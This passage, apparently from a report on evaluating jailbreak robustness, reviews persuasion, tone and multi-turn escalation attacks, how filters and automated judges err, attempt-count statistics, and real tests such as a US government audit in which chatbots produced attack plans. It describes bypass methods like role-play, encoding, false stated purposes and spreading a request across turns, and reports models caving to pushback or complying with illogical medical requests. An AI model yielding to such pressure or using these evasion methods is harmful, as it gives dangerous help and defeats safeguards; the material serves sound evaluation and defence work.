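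*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) similarly found that the incentives companies often write into system prompts, such as telling a model that user satisfaction is its main measure of success, had little effect when they only restated an aim the model already had. Incentives did affect behaviour when researchers changed the rewards within the task itself, for instance by subtracting a penalty.

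The evidence on threats is less uniform. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, put 570 exam questions to four inexpensive models in seven tones, from extreme flattery to threats of destruction. Compared with the bare question, threats lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points on GPT-5 nano, 7 on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 2 on GPT-4o, and raised it by 1 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of GPT-5 nano's drop seems related to the content of the threats rather than to the distraction of an added sentence, since polite sentences lowered its accuracy by only one or two points.

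Dobariya and Kumar's earlier study had attracted attention by finding that GPT-4o scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. That gap was equal to two of the study's 50 questions, and it nearly vanished on the 570 questions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) also found that the effects of tone largely disappeared when results were combined across subjects, and that the few significant effects were in humanities subjects such as philosophy and law.

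None of these experiments tested safeguards, because the models had no reason to refuse an exam question. They do show why compliance and accuracy need to be measured separately. Flattery made the models in the 2026 Wharton study slightly more compliant, but it cut Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's accuracy by 10 points in Dobariya and Kumar's test. Someone who gets past a refusal this way may receive a worse answer than the model could otherwise have given, and a test that counts only refusals would not detect the difference.

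### Giving up a correct answer

A user may ask a factual question, get the right answer and reply that it is wrong. The model ought to reconsider if the user offers a good argument, but stand by its answer if the user merely insists. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) discusses work by Xu and colleagues (2024), who found that repeated or strategically framed appeals gradually changed what models said.

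Models sometimes comply with illogical requests even when the user doesn't insist. *When helpfulness backfires* tested five leading models with medical requests that misrepresented how equivalent drugs relate to each other. The models had the knowledge to recognise that the requests made no sense, yet compliance reached 100% in some cases. Compliance fell when the researchers told the models that they could decline and should recall the facts first. Further training on illogical requests also reduced it, without lowering the models' scores on general tests.

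A test of how a model responds to pushback has to include answers that were wrong to begin with. Otherwise a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score. The useful figures are how often the model abandons a right answer and how often it corrects a wrong one, each with and without a real argument from the user.

Models that back down on facts when a user objects do not necessarily back down on refusals too, because developers train models specifically to refuse certain requests, and much less specifically to stand by a particular fact about a drug. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) tested a case between the two, an explicit medical order that would harm a patient. They gave 20 models about ten million scenarios, each either neutral or with one of six kinds of social pressure modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments,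 in which people believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks. In part of the test, they defined the safe and unsafe choices in advance, which removes most of the doubt about whether a judge has scored an answer correctly.

### Escalation over many turns

Commitment was the most effective principle in the newer Wharton study, and it is the simplest case of gradual escalation. The user first asked for something related that the model would explain, then made the real request. Microsoft's Crescendo method extends this over several more exchanges.

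A filter that checks one message at a time is poorly suited to stopping a user who spreads a harmful request over several messages. For example, a filter might score each message for harm from 0 to 1 and block anything above 0.5. It would pass eight messages that each score 0.2, even if the eight answers together amounted to something it would have blocked if requested in a single message. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch this user but also block many students and nurses with legitimate questions. The last message may also look harmless by itself because it only refers to earlier ones, for instance by asking for more detail on the third point.

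The model reads the whole conversation, but by the eighth message that includes seven of its own helpful answers, and the most plausible next step is another one. It would have refused the same request if the user had made it plainly at the start. Hagendorff and colleagues saw this contrast when they compared direct requests with ten-turn conversations.

A test with single messages can therefore make a model look much safer than it is. The tester has to hold whole conversations and adapt each message to the last reply, and the judge has to read the whole transcript because the harmful content may be spread across several answers. It also helps to send the final request by itself in a new conversation. If the model refuses it there but answers it at the end of the original conversation, the escalation made the difference. The turn limit also matters, since a five-turn test like Cisco's could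 miss an attack that needs eight turns.

Developers can respond with a filter that reads the whole conversation, but they then need to test it on long, harmless conversations about sensitive subjects, because a toxicology student's questions may also become more specific with every message.

### Why pressure works

Meincke and colleagues say they do not know exactly why persuasion works on language models. They think the most plausible explanation is that models learn human social patterns from text, such as deferring to experts and returning favours, and that training on human feedback then reinforces those patterns. Either part of this explanation could be true without the other. A model that learned the patterns from text would respond to social cues even if nobody had ever rewarded it for being agreeable. The cause could instead be rewards for pleasing people, in which case the competing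 aims that Wei and colleagues described would predict much the same behaviour.

Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that models were more likely to follow an instruction if a survey of people supposedly favoured it, but that a survey of AI systems had no effect. This fits the first explanation, because human writing contains many examples of people following other people and very few of anyone following a poll of chatbots. It also fits the second, because models learn to please people and not other AI systems. The medical study favours training to please, since explicit permission to decline was enough to reduce compliance.

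A less psychological explanation is that the model uses context to infer the purpose of a request. A chemistry question from a known expert or in the middle of a chemistry lesson is more likely to be legitimate than the same question without context, and a sensible human adviser would consider this. On this explanation, the model's mistake is relying on claims it can't check. This fits the large differences in the 2025 study between the neutral prompts, which contained no deliberate persuasion. It also fits the strong effect of commitment, where the model's earlier answer supplies relevant chemistry as well as a precedent.

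The Wharton experiments cannot separate these explanations because they used finished commercial models. A better experiment would compare copies of one open model taken after pre-training, after further training on example conversations, and after developers have also rewarded it for answers people like. Each copy would need the same brief training in refusing, since a pre-trained model has no refusals to overcome. If social patterns in text are enough, persuasion should already work on the first copy. If the cause is training to please, the effect should be weak in the first copy and much stronger in the third.

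To test the role of context, the researchers could add another control to each pair of prompts, with the same information but no social appeal. For commitment, they could present the earlier answer as a document that somebody else wrote. If compliance rose as much as it does after the model's own answer, a tendency to stay consistent would not explain the increase. I expect that different principles work for different reasons and would need different remedies. Developers can change how they reward a model much more easily than they can remove ordinary human behaviour from its training text.

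### Whether a model can be coerced

Each of these explanations describes how text changes the probability of other text, and none requires the model to feel anything. Fear isn't needed to explain why a threat lowers a model's exam score, since flattery lowered one model's score even more. Meincke and colleagues write that models behave "as if" they were human, but don't claim that the models have experiences. The experiments don't rule out experience either. A model's own statements are poor evidence either way, because it learned from human writing how people under pressure talk. Calling a model "coerced" describes, at most, what the user did.

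In August 2025, Anthropic gave its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation in its chat apps. The company said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, and described the measure as a precaution with little downside in case it does. In tests before release, Opus 4 had consistently avoided harmful tasks and had shown what Anthropic called apparent distress when users persisted with them. The feature was meant for rare, extreme cases, such as a user who keeps demanding sexual content involving children after the model has repeatedly refused and tried to change the subject. Anthropic directed the models not to end a conversation if the user might be at risk of harming themselves or others.

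One objection is that signs of distress mean little in a system that developers have trained on human writing and taught to refuse harmful tasks. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued in the same month that research into AI welfare was premature and dangerous, partly because it could encourage people to believe that chatbots are conscious and to become unhealthily attached to them. Anthropic's case requires only that the precaution has few drawbacks, whether or not the models are conscious. That depends on how often a model cuts off someone with a legitimate reason to persist, and on whether Suleyman is right about the effect on users.

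The measure does little as a safeguard against a determined user, who can open a new conversation immediately or edit an earlier message. A new conversation removes the series of helpful answers that gradual escalation depends on, but editing an earlier message keeps everything before it, so a user who has spent several turns preparing the model loses very little.

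## Setting up a test and grading the answers

A success rate depends on the test as well as on the model. When Zeng and colleagues reported that their persuasion attacks worked on at least 92% of requests, they had allowed up to 400 messages for each one. If every message had the same chance of working, a chance of just 0.6% would produce that figure. (Their other results show that some techniques worked far more often.)

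*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares a success rate to the survival rate in a clinical trial. Doctors care about the trial's patients mainly because they represent a larger population, and the attacks in a test of a chat model likewise represent many others that nobody has tried. Testers therefore need to specify which attacks the test should represent, and what would count as success, before they send the first prompt.

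### The attacker

Testers have to decide what access the attacker has, how skilled they are, how much they can spend, and whether they know how the safeguards work. A teenager who copies a prompt from a forum calls for a different test than a criminal group with a month to work on the attack.

Someone using a chat app can only type messages. A customer who connects to the model through a programming interface can often also write the system prompt and change the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. Changing either can make bypass attempts succeed considerably more often, so a test that uses only the chat app may understate what such a customer could do.

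The attacker's skill matters at least as much. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied defences against which automated single-message attacks had reported single-digit success rates. Human testers who could hold a conversation succeeded on more than 70% of requests. Because both the attacker and the number of turns changed, we can't tell how much each contributed. The number of turns clearly matters by itself, though not always in the same direction. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that 15 commercial models ranked differently in single-message and multi-turn tests, and that a few resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-message ones.

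Testers can express the attacker's budget as a number of attempts or as money. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to pay to find a reliable bypass for each model. A price is easier than a percentage to compare with the value of the output, but it applies only to one search method. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, the search consisted of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts. Where those found nothing, FAR.AI could give only a minimum price for its own method, and a better search might still find a cheap bypass.

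Most public tests use a fixed list of known attacks, which makes them easy to repeat. But a developer can train a model to resist the listed attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Adaptive tests take more work and two teams may get different results, but a fixed list cannot show what a determined attacker would achieve.

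### Harms and requests

The requests are a sample of the harms the testers care about, so a set full of insults and adult content is a poor guide to whether a model will help with biological weapons. The requests also have to be harmful if answered, which is less common than one would expect.

AdvBench, from 2023, is a list of about 500 short harmful instructions published with an automated search attack. HarmBench followed in 2024 with 510 harmful behaviours and a common procedure for comparing attacks. Both lists are in English, and because they are public, a developer can train a model on the exact wording. AdvBench also contains many slightly different requests for the same thing, such as instructions for a bomb. An average over such requests mostly measures how the model handles the repeated subject. Researchers still use both lists, often in reduced form.

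Chouldechova and colleagues examined another public set, of 160 requests in 16 categories. Without any attack, models had "failed" on 31% to 52% of them. Many of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The set's creators had reported a success rate above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and treated it as a serious failure. A tester can avoid this mistake by reading each request and asking what harm a full answer would do.

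MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops standard tests for AI, has tried to build a more careful set of attacks. MLCommons (2026) complained that testers often relied on informal collections, so two organisations could both claim to have tested for jailbreaks after trying quite different attacks. Its method, published in February 2026 before the current version of its test, assigns each attack to exactly one category based on how it works, which shows which categories a test has missed.

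In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight systems 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. They gave the requests first as written and then disguised with known techniques. They tried twelve techniques but left one out of the results because of a problem with the automated judges. Their main measure, the resilience gap, is the share of acceptable answers without an attack minus the share under attack. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points.

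That average describes few of the systems well. The three smaller ones had a mean gap of about 21 points. If all eight count equally, the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues say that these systems may be robust, may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or may have refused because they recognised the disguise. They also mention errors by the judges.

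The benchmark's designers also acknowledge that it covers only single text messages, with no conversations, images or tools, and that it uses known attacks instead of looking for new ones. MLCommons keeps the attacks secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on them and for anyone to misuse them, but it also means outsiders need permission to check the work.

Most test sets have gaps in language coverage. A public set from July 2026 contains 4,216 tests in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and five other African languages, which its organisers selected from more than 42,000 submissions. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, nobody has yet published results for particular models. Keeping prompts secret is easier than filling these gaps. Scale AI has published only about half of the 1,010 harmful prompts in *Fortress*, so it can check whether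 a model does suspiciously well on the public half.

### Harmless requests as controls

A harmless counterpart works best if it shares the subject and much of the vocabulary of the harmful request. In one such pair, the harmful request is for a tutorial on making a bomb and the harmless one is for a tutorial on how bomb technology has changed in recent decades. A model that refuses both is reacting to the word "bomb", and a harmless request on an unrelated subject, such as a soup recipe, would not reveal this.

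Testers should also put harmless requests through the same disguise as the harmful ones. Suppose a model refuses nearly every harmful request in verse. If it answers harmless requests in verse, it is probably detecting the harm. If it refuses those too, it has learned to refuse verse, and a user who tries another style may get through. If it tries to help but misreads the requests, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with encoded ones, the attack's low success rate reflects the model's lack of ability.

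This last case is common enough to distort comparisons. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 272 studies and ran 20 attacks on 11 models. They found that a low success rate sometimes meant the model had failed to carry out the disguised task. Controls in the same disguise would also help explain why some systems in the MLCommons test seemed to become safer under attack.

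### The model alone or the whole product

Most researchers have tested attacks on a model without the filters that a developer would normally put around it. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what changes when filters are included. They merged several public request sets, removed near-duplicates and kept 417 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic. They then tried ten published attacks on seven models, though not every attack on every model, and recorded whether each of six filters flagged the request or the answer.

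Nearly every attack was detected by at least one filter. For example, an attack that presents harmful requests as programming tasks succeeded 71% of the time against GPT-4o without a filter. OpenAI's moderation filter missed 41% of these attacks, Meta's Llama Guard missed 13%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, missed 2%. OpenAI's moderation filter caught 10% when it checked the request and 59% when it checked the answer, so a test that checked only requests would have made it seem much less effective.

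When Xin and colleagues calculated the share of attacks that a filter misses, they included attacks that the model itself refused, so that share is not a success rate. One attack on a small Llama 2 model succeeded 17% of the time, yet OpenAI's filter let 57% of the attempts through. At least 40% of all attempts therefore passed the filter but failed as attacks, and the answers to them contained nothing for a filter to catch.

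The figure that matters to a user is the share of attacks that both succeed and get past the filter. The published numbers give only a range for it. For the programming attack on GPT-4o, 71% succeeded and 41% got past OpenAI's filter, so between 12% and 41% of all attacks did both. With Llama Guard, the range is zero to 13%. Both filters help in this case, but how much they help depends on how many of the successful attacks also get past them.

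Meta's Prompt Guard let through almost none of the attacks in most of the tests, but it also flagged 100% of their harmless counterparts, so its success against attacks doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. Llama Guard flagged 6% of the harmless requests and o3 flagged 14%.

Xin and colleagues mostly used attacks designed to fool a model, not a filter, and their budget didn't allow many attempts. Their results are good evidence that earlier studies overstated how well existing attacks would work on a filtered product, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who knows about the filter and adjusts to it.

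Where possible, testers should test both the full product and the model without its filters. Testing the product shows what a user could get today, while testing the model alone shows how much the product's safety depends on the filters. If the model alone complies with 90% of bypass attempts, a single weakness in the filters leaves the product nearly unprotected. Outside testers usually need the developer's help to test the model alone, because they can't switch off a hosted product's filters themselves.

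### The instructions a model already has

A company that builds a product on a chat model usually writes its own system prompt, which might tell the model to act as a maths teacher or a friendly shop assistant. Most tests leave out such instructions, which have nothing to do with safety. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, found that these instructions can greatly change how often jailbreaks succeed.

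The researchers prepared three kinds of attack against seven open models with no special instructions, then sent the same attacks to the same models after giving them one of five personalities, based on a standard scheme in psychology. Without an attack, the models refused every harmful request, whatever their personality. In the most extreme case, an attack on a small Llama 2 model succeeded 2% of the time by default and 58% of the time when the system prompt gave the model a conscientious personality. The success rate of a different attack on a Llama 3.1 model fell from 54% to 2% with one of the personalities.

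With 50 requests in each test, 2% is one request and 58% is 29, so chance can't explain the difference. The researchers also report that at least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 pairings of model and attack. This is weaker evidence, because with five personalities tested in each pairing, some small increases over the default would occur by chance.

Ordinary job descriptions had similar effects. Park and colleagues tested a larger Llama 2 model with 15 role prompts that users had shared online. The attack succeeded 14% of the time by default. Telling the model to be a philosophy tutor raised this rate by 50 percentage points, while telling it to be a performance engineer lowered it by 10.

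The same personality had very different effects on different models and attacks, so it would be a mistake to conclude that philosophy tutors are dangerous and engineers are safe. The wording also mattered. The original prompt for an agreeable personality reduced the success rate on the larger Llama 2 model from the default 14% to 6%, but ten paraphrases averaged 18%.

The internal refusal signal that Arditi and colleagues identified may be part of the explanation. Park and colleagues trained a simple program to predict whether an attack would succeed, using the model's internal activity just before it answered. Attacks succeeded more often under instructions that moved this activity towards the side the program associated with success (a correlation of 0.94 across the six conditions). This doesn't establish that the movement caused the failures, and the program predicted less well for the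 shared role prompts when the researchers had trained it only on the personalities.

All seven models are small or old by current standards, so the size of the effect on today's commercial products is unknown. Still, it takes little extra work for testers to repeat a test with several of the system prompts that customers use and report the worst result as well as the average. Two of the Llama models show why one result isn't enough. Under one attack, they failed 88% and 90% of the time by default, but across the personalities the first model's failure rate never fell below 72%, while the second's fell as low as 38%.

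### What counts as a successful answer

Some early studies used a simple program to search for stock refusal phrases and counted every answer without one as a successful bypass. This method also counts gibberish, vague generalities and polite changes of subject as successes, even though such answers are of no use to anyone.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, assembled 313 harmful requests and an automated grader to distinguish useful answers from empty ones. The grader checks whether the model refused and, if not, how specific and convincing its answer is. A refusal scores zero, and an empty answer scores little more. Earlier grading methods rated many bypasses as much more effective than human graders did. The researchers also found that bypasses that overcame a model's refusals tended to make the model less capable.

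A specific and convincing answer may still be wrong. A grader who doesn't know chemistry can't tell a working synthesis from one that only sounds plausible, and neither can many model judges. For the most serious harms, experts need to read at least some of the answers. For other harms, a general standard may be enough if testers state what it measures. Maple and colleagues score answers separately for legitimization (whether the answer treats the harm as acceptable) and enablement (whether it helps someone cause the harm). An answer that praises violence without explaining how to commit it could be unsafe by this standard but useless to an attacker.

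Scale AI gives its graders a separate list of criteria for each request. This takes far more preparation than asking a single question such as "Is this harmful?", but it leaves less to the graders' judgment.

### How judges err

Reading tens of thousands of answers takes people too long, so researchers usually have a language model judge them. The judge's mistakes matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 20 of them are real successes for the attacker. A judge that catches 90% of real successes finds 18 of the 20. If it also wrongly flags 3% of the other 980, it adds about 29 false successes. The tester then counts about 47 successes and reports a rate of 4.7% instead of 2%.

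If the developer halves the number of real successes to ten, the judge flags about nine of them and 30 other answers. The reported rate falls only from 4.7% to 3.9%, which makes a large improvement look small. If the developer eliminated successes altogether, the reported rate would still be 3%. The same judge would distort the results much less in a test of a model with weak safeguards. With 500 real successes among 1,000 answers, it would flag 465, which is close enough for most purposes.

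Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. The expected rate is

reported rate = c × a + f × (1 − a),

where a is the true success rate, c is the share of real successes that the judge catches and f is the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. Testers who know c and f can work backwards, since a = (reported rate − f) / (c − f). In the example, this is (4.74% − 3%) / (90% − 3%), or 2%. The correction is fragile when the true rate is low. If the judge's false-flag rate were really 4%, the corrected rate would be under 1%.

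A tester can read all 47 flagged answers. Finding the two that the judge missed is harder, because they are among the 953 unflagged answers, and a random sample of 100 of those would probably contain neither. It is more efficient to give the judge a separate set of answers that people have already identified as real successes and count how many it flags.

The judge in the older version of the MLCommons test made large errors. According to MLCommons, it passed 17.1% of unsafe answers as safe and marked 29.7% of safe answers as unsafe. If these rates were the same with and without an attack, the formula implies that the measured resilience gap was only about half the true one (82.9% − 29.7% = 53.2%). MLCommons considered the errors too large for high-stakes decisions. Part of the imbalance is deliberate. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) explains that the designers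 of the underlying safety test set its judges to avoid passing unsafe answers, even though this meant more false flags. That is reasonable for finding answers that people should read, but it makes a judge poorly suited to measuring low rates. The judges for version 1.0 also tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.

A judge's errors distort a comparison even more when they differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true attack success rate is 50% on each of two models, and the judge grades about 80% of the answers from each correctly. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on the first model and counts more failures as successes on the second. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

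Chouldechova and colleagues also cite real cases. Two common kinds of judge often mistook one type of refusal from Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks that use gibberish may cause a model to produce nonsense that a judge then counts as a success. Some model judges favor text they wrote. Hong and colleagues judged identical answers twice, giving the judge a different description of the harmful request each time, and got different success rates. Testers therefore need to compare the judge with human graders separately for each model and each kind of attack, and publish the exact instructions they gave the judge.

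### One attempt or two hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker needs about 139 attempts for an even chance.

Applying the formula to the average success rate over all requests can give the wrong result, because it assumes that every request is equally easy to unblock. Suppose that half the requests have a success probability of 1% and the model always refuses the other half. The average success rate is 0.5%. After 200 attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded on 87% of the first half and none of the second, which makes 43% overall.

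| Requests behind an average of 0.5% | Success with one attempt | Success with 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All have a 0.5% chance | 0.5% | 63% |
| Half have a 1% chance, half have none | 0.5% | 43% |
| One in 200 always works, the rest never do | 0.5% | 0.5% |

An average based on one attempt per request therefore can't distinguish a model that almost anyone could get past by trying repeatedly from one that has a few fixed gaps. Limits on repeated attempts would help only with the first model. To tell the two apart, testers have to try each request many times and publish the results for each request.

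Chouldechova and colleagues tested two small Llama 2 models at increasing temperatures. The average success rate for one attempt stayed near 20% over most of the range. The chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose, because many requests that had almost no chance of succeeding now had a small one. An earlier study had concluded that some settings made the models more vulnerable, but much of the increase came from counting the best of many attempts.

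The same earlier study reported that its own method succeeded 89% of the time and a well-known automated search only 31%. But it generated 392 answers to each request with its own method, using a second model to choose the most promising one, and only one answer with the search. Even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts. The method may still be better than the search, but we can't tell from these two percentages.

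A new attack that uses many attempts should at least beat sending the same request repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature, and the judge marked at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 sophisticated attacks, which used a different judge, the best attack reached 88% and most stayed below 60%.

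Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts, which casts some doubt on the 83%. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers would flag at least one in a set of 50 harmless answers 78% of the time. A judge's mistakes on the same request are probably related, so the true effect would be smaller, but a person should still read the flagged answers before they are counted as successes.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that nothing changes between them. A person who learns from each refusal will do better than it predicts. A person will do worse if the developer closes their account after the tenth attempt, or if a filter blocks the same text every time.

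### Putting an interval on a rate

A rate from a sample of requests is uncertain even if the judge makes no mistakes. For a rate r from n independent attempts, the usual 95% interval is approximately

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

With 20 successes in 1,000, the approximation gives a range of 1.1% to 2.9%. It is unreliable for small samples and for rates close to zero. It would give a lower limit below zero for the single success in 50 that Park and colleagues observed. A better formula, published by the statistician Edwin Wilson in 1927, gives 0.4% to 10% for that result and 44% to 71% for their 29 in 50. Most statistical software includes it.

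If none of n attempts succeeds, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true success rate is roughly 3/n. Zero successes in 1,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%. If every attempt had that chance, somebody who made 200 attempts would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that reports no bypasses should say how many attempts the testers made.

The number of attempts can also exaggerate how much evidence there is. If testers disguise each of 24 requests in 11 ways, they get 264 answers, but the answers to one request tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the test is no more informative than one with 24 answers, and a rate of 25% would have an interval of 12% to 45%. Testers can allow for this by repeatedly drawing random samples of requests, keeping all the answers to each, and measuring how much the rate varies between samples.

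Intervals of this kind don't account for errors caused by a biased judge or a badly chosen set of requests. A larger sample narrows the interval without correcting these errors, so the tester becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

### Comparing rates from different papers

According to Hong and colleagues, every success rate depends on the particular model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge. Papers usually differ in several of these at once. Even two papers that name the same attack may have used different models to write its prompts, and Hong and colleagues found that this choice alone changed the success rate. They also found that leaving out a single method could reverse the advantage of one category of attacks over another.

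Papers also use the same name for different measures. Hagendorff and colleagues' 97% is based on only the best result for each request, while the 62% from the Italian poetry study is an average over single attempts. Neither study tested whether conversations work better than poems, so we shouldn't conclude that from these two figures.

Results from successive versions of the same benchmark can't always be compared, as the two MLCommons releases show. In version 0.5, the attacks reduced the average safety score by 19.81 points, and in version 1.0 the average gap was 7.57. We can't reliably tell from this difference whether models have become safer, because version 0.5 tested 39 models with 1,200 requests, while version 1.0 tested eight systems with 264 requests, different attacks and a new judging procedure.

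Rates for different models are comparable when the same team has used the same requests, number of attempts and judge, and has checked that the judge is about equally accurate for each model. To show that a new model is safer, a developer can also run the old one through the new test. If the old model is no longer available, the developer can at least use the new judge to grade the old model's stored answers, which removes one difference between the tests.

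## What tests of deployed chat models have found

In the second half of 2026, outside testers published several large tests of commercial chat models. FAR.AI found no universal bypass of Claude Fable 5, an Italian researcher got hundreds of harmful answers out of the same model, and US government investigators got four chat services to help plan attacks. These results seem contradictory mostly because the testers tried different things and counted success differently. It is harder to say how much any of the models' answers would have helped a real attacker.

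### The US government's covert test

In 2025, *Science & Tech Spotlight*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, described all generative AI systems of the time as open to misuse despite their safeguards. In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The agency released its test results on 18 November 2026 in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814).

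Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* reports tests of Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The investigators randomly assigned the platforms to two groups, seeking plans for a bombing meant to kill many people from one pair and plans for an attack on the electrical grid from the other. Every platform refused at first. The investigators then used well-known techniques, including role-play, encoded text, false stated purposes and gradual escalation, and got a plan from each platform in under 12 hours. The published report omits the prompts and doesn't identify which platform produced which plan.

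The GAO had experts check the plans and sent investigators to some of the sites. According to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Kevin Walsh, who directs the agency's technology audits, said a bomb squad commander had confirmed that the explosive would detonate. But IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions mistakes in the plans, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers, and an attack date that didn't match any scheduled event. The GAO called the plans "largely viable" but did not claim that an attack based on them would have succeeded.

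According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. When OpenAI asked the GAO to clarify where the details came from, the agency referred to its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information an attacker could use.

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and said three fell short of its policies. That rate, under 1%, would be good in most tests of single requests. But it tells us little about whether an attacker assembling a plan gets what they want, because the attacker can use many harmless answers and may need only a few that the model should have refused.

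The company also ran the same requests on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which refused the ones that had led to the three bad answers. The GAO did not verify this test. The result is weak evidence that the newer model would have stopped the investigators, because they had adapted their requests to the old model's refusals and would have done the same with the new one.

Safeguards outside the model did not stop the investigators either. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, told the GAO that it considers paid American accounts like the investigators' less risky than free or foreign ones, and so moderates them differently. An attacker with a paid American account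 would presumably get the same treatment.

Anthropic objected that the test captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between platforms. The GAO agreed on all three points. Even if we treat the four platforms as four trials of the same thing, four successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 51%, by Wilson's formula. The test does show that investigators using known techniques could bypass each product's safeguards within a day. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings, but WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* quotes the company's letter as accepting that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request.

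### The price of a reliable bypass

The GAO's limit of 12 hours is a rough measure of effort. FAR.AI tried to measure effort more precisely in the leaderboard it launched on 29 July 2026. It combined publicly documented techniques into attacks, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models, and estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find one universal bypass by random search. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* gives these results:

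| Model | Universal bypasses among 1,000 random attacks | Universal bypasses among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal bypasses, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 2% to 46%. The prices in the table assume random search, so a skilled attacker would probably pay less. Even an unskilled attacker might not have to search for long. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that some components came from public forums and could be found in about 15 minutes.

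The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a bypass as universal if it works in at least one of five domains. An attacker who wanted help with a particular kind of weapon might therefore have to find several universal bypasses before one worked for that weapon. Cyberattacks were the cheapest domain on Grok 4.5, at $24.

The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower limit, because 1,000 random attacks could all fail even if about one in 330 were a universal bypass. The real cost of random search could be far higher, or infinite if no combination of these components works. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks and left out the more complex, expensive ones that it calls dynamic.

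FAR.AI credits the two stronger models' results to several independent layers of protection. This is plausible, but a comparison of four finished products can't show which layer stopped an attack or whether the layers were independent. Two developers did resist this set of attacks in mid-2026, and FAR.AI argues from this that the weaker models' failures were avoidable. It also argues that those failures matter beyond the models' own users, since an attacker refused by one service can try another.

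The nonprofit plans to update the leaderboard with every major release. The July prices should not be applied to later models. By December, the Gray Swan tracker described by iAfrica covered several of these: Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### Three Claude models and 7,826 requests

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, looked for individual harmful answers rather than universal bypasses. Franco, who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to child safety. A separate language model with no safety training wrote the attacks.

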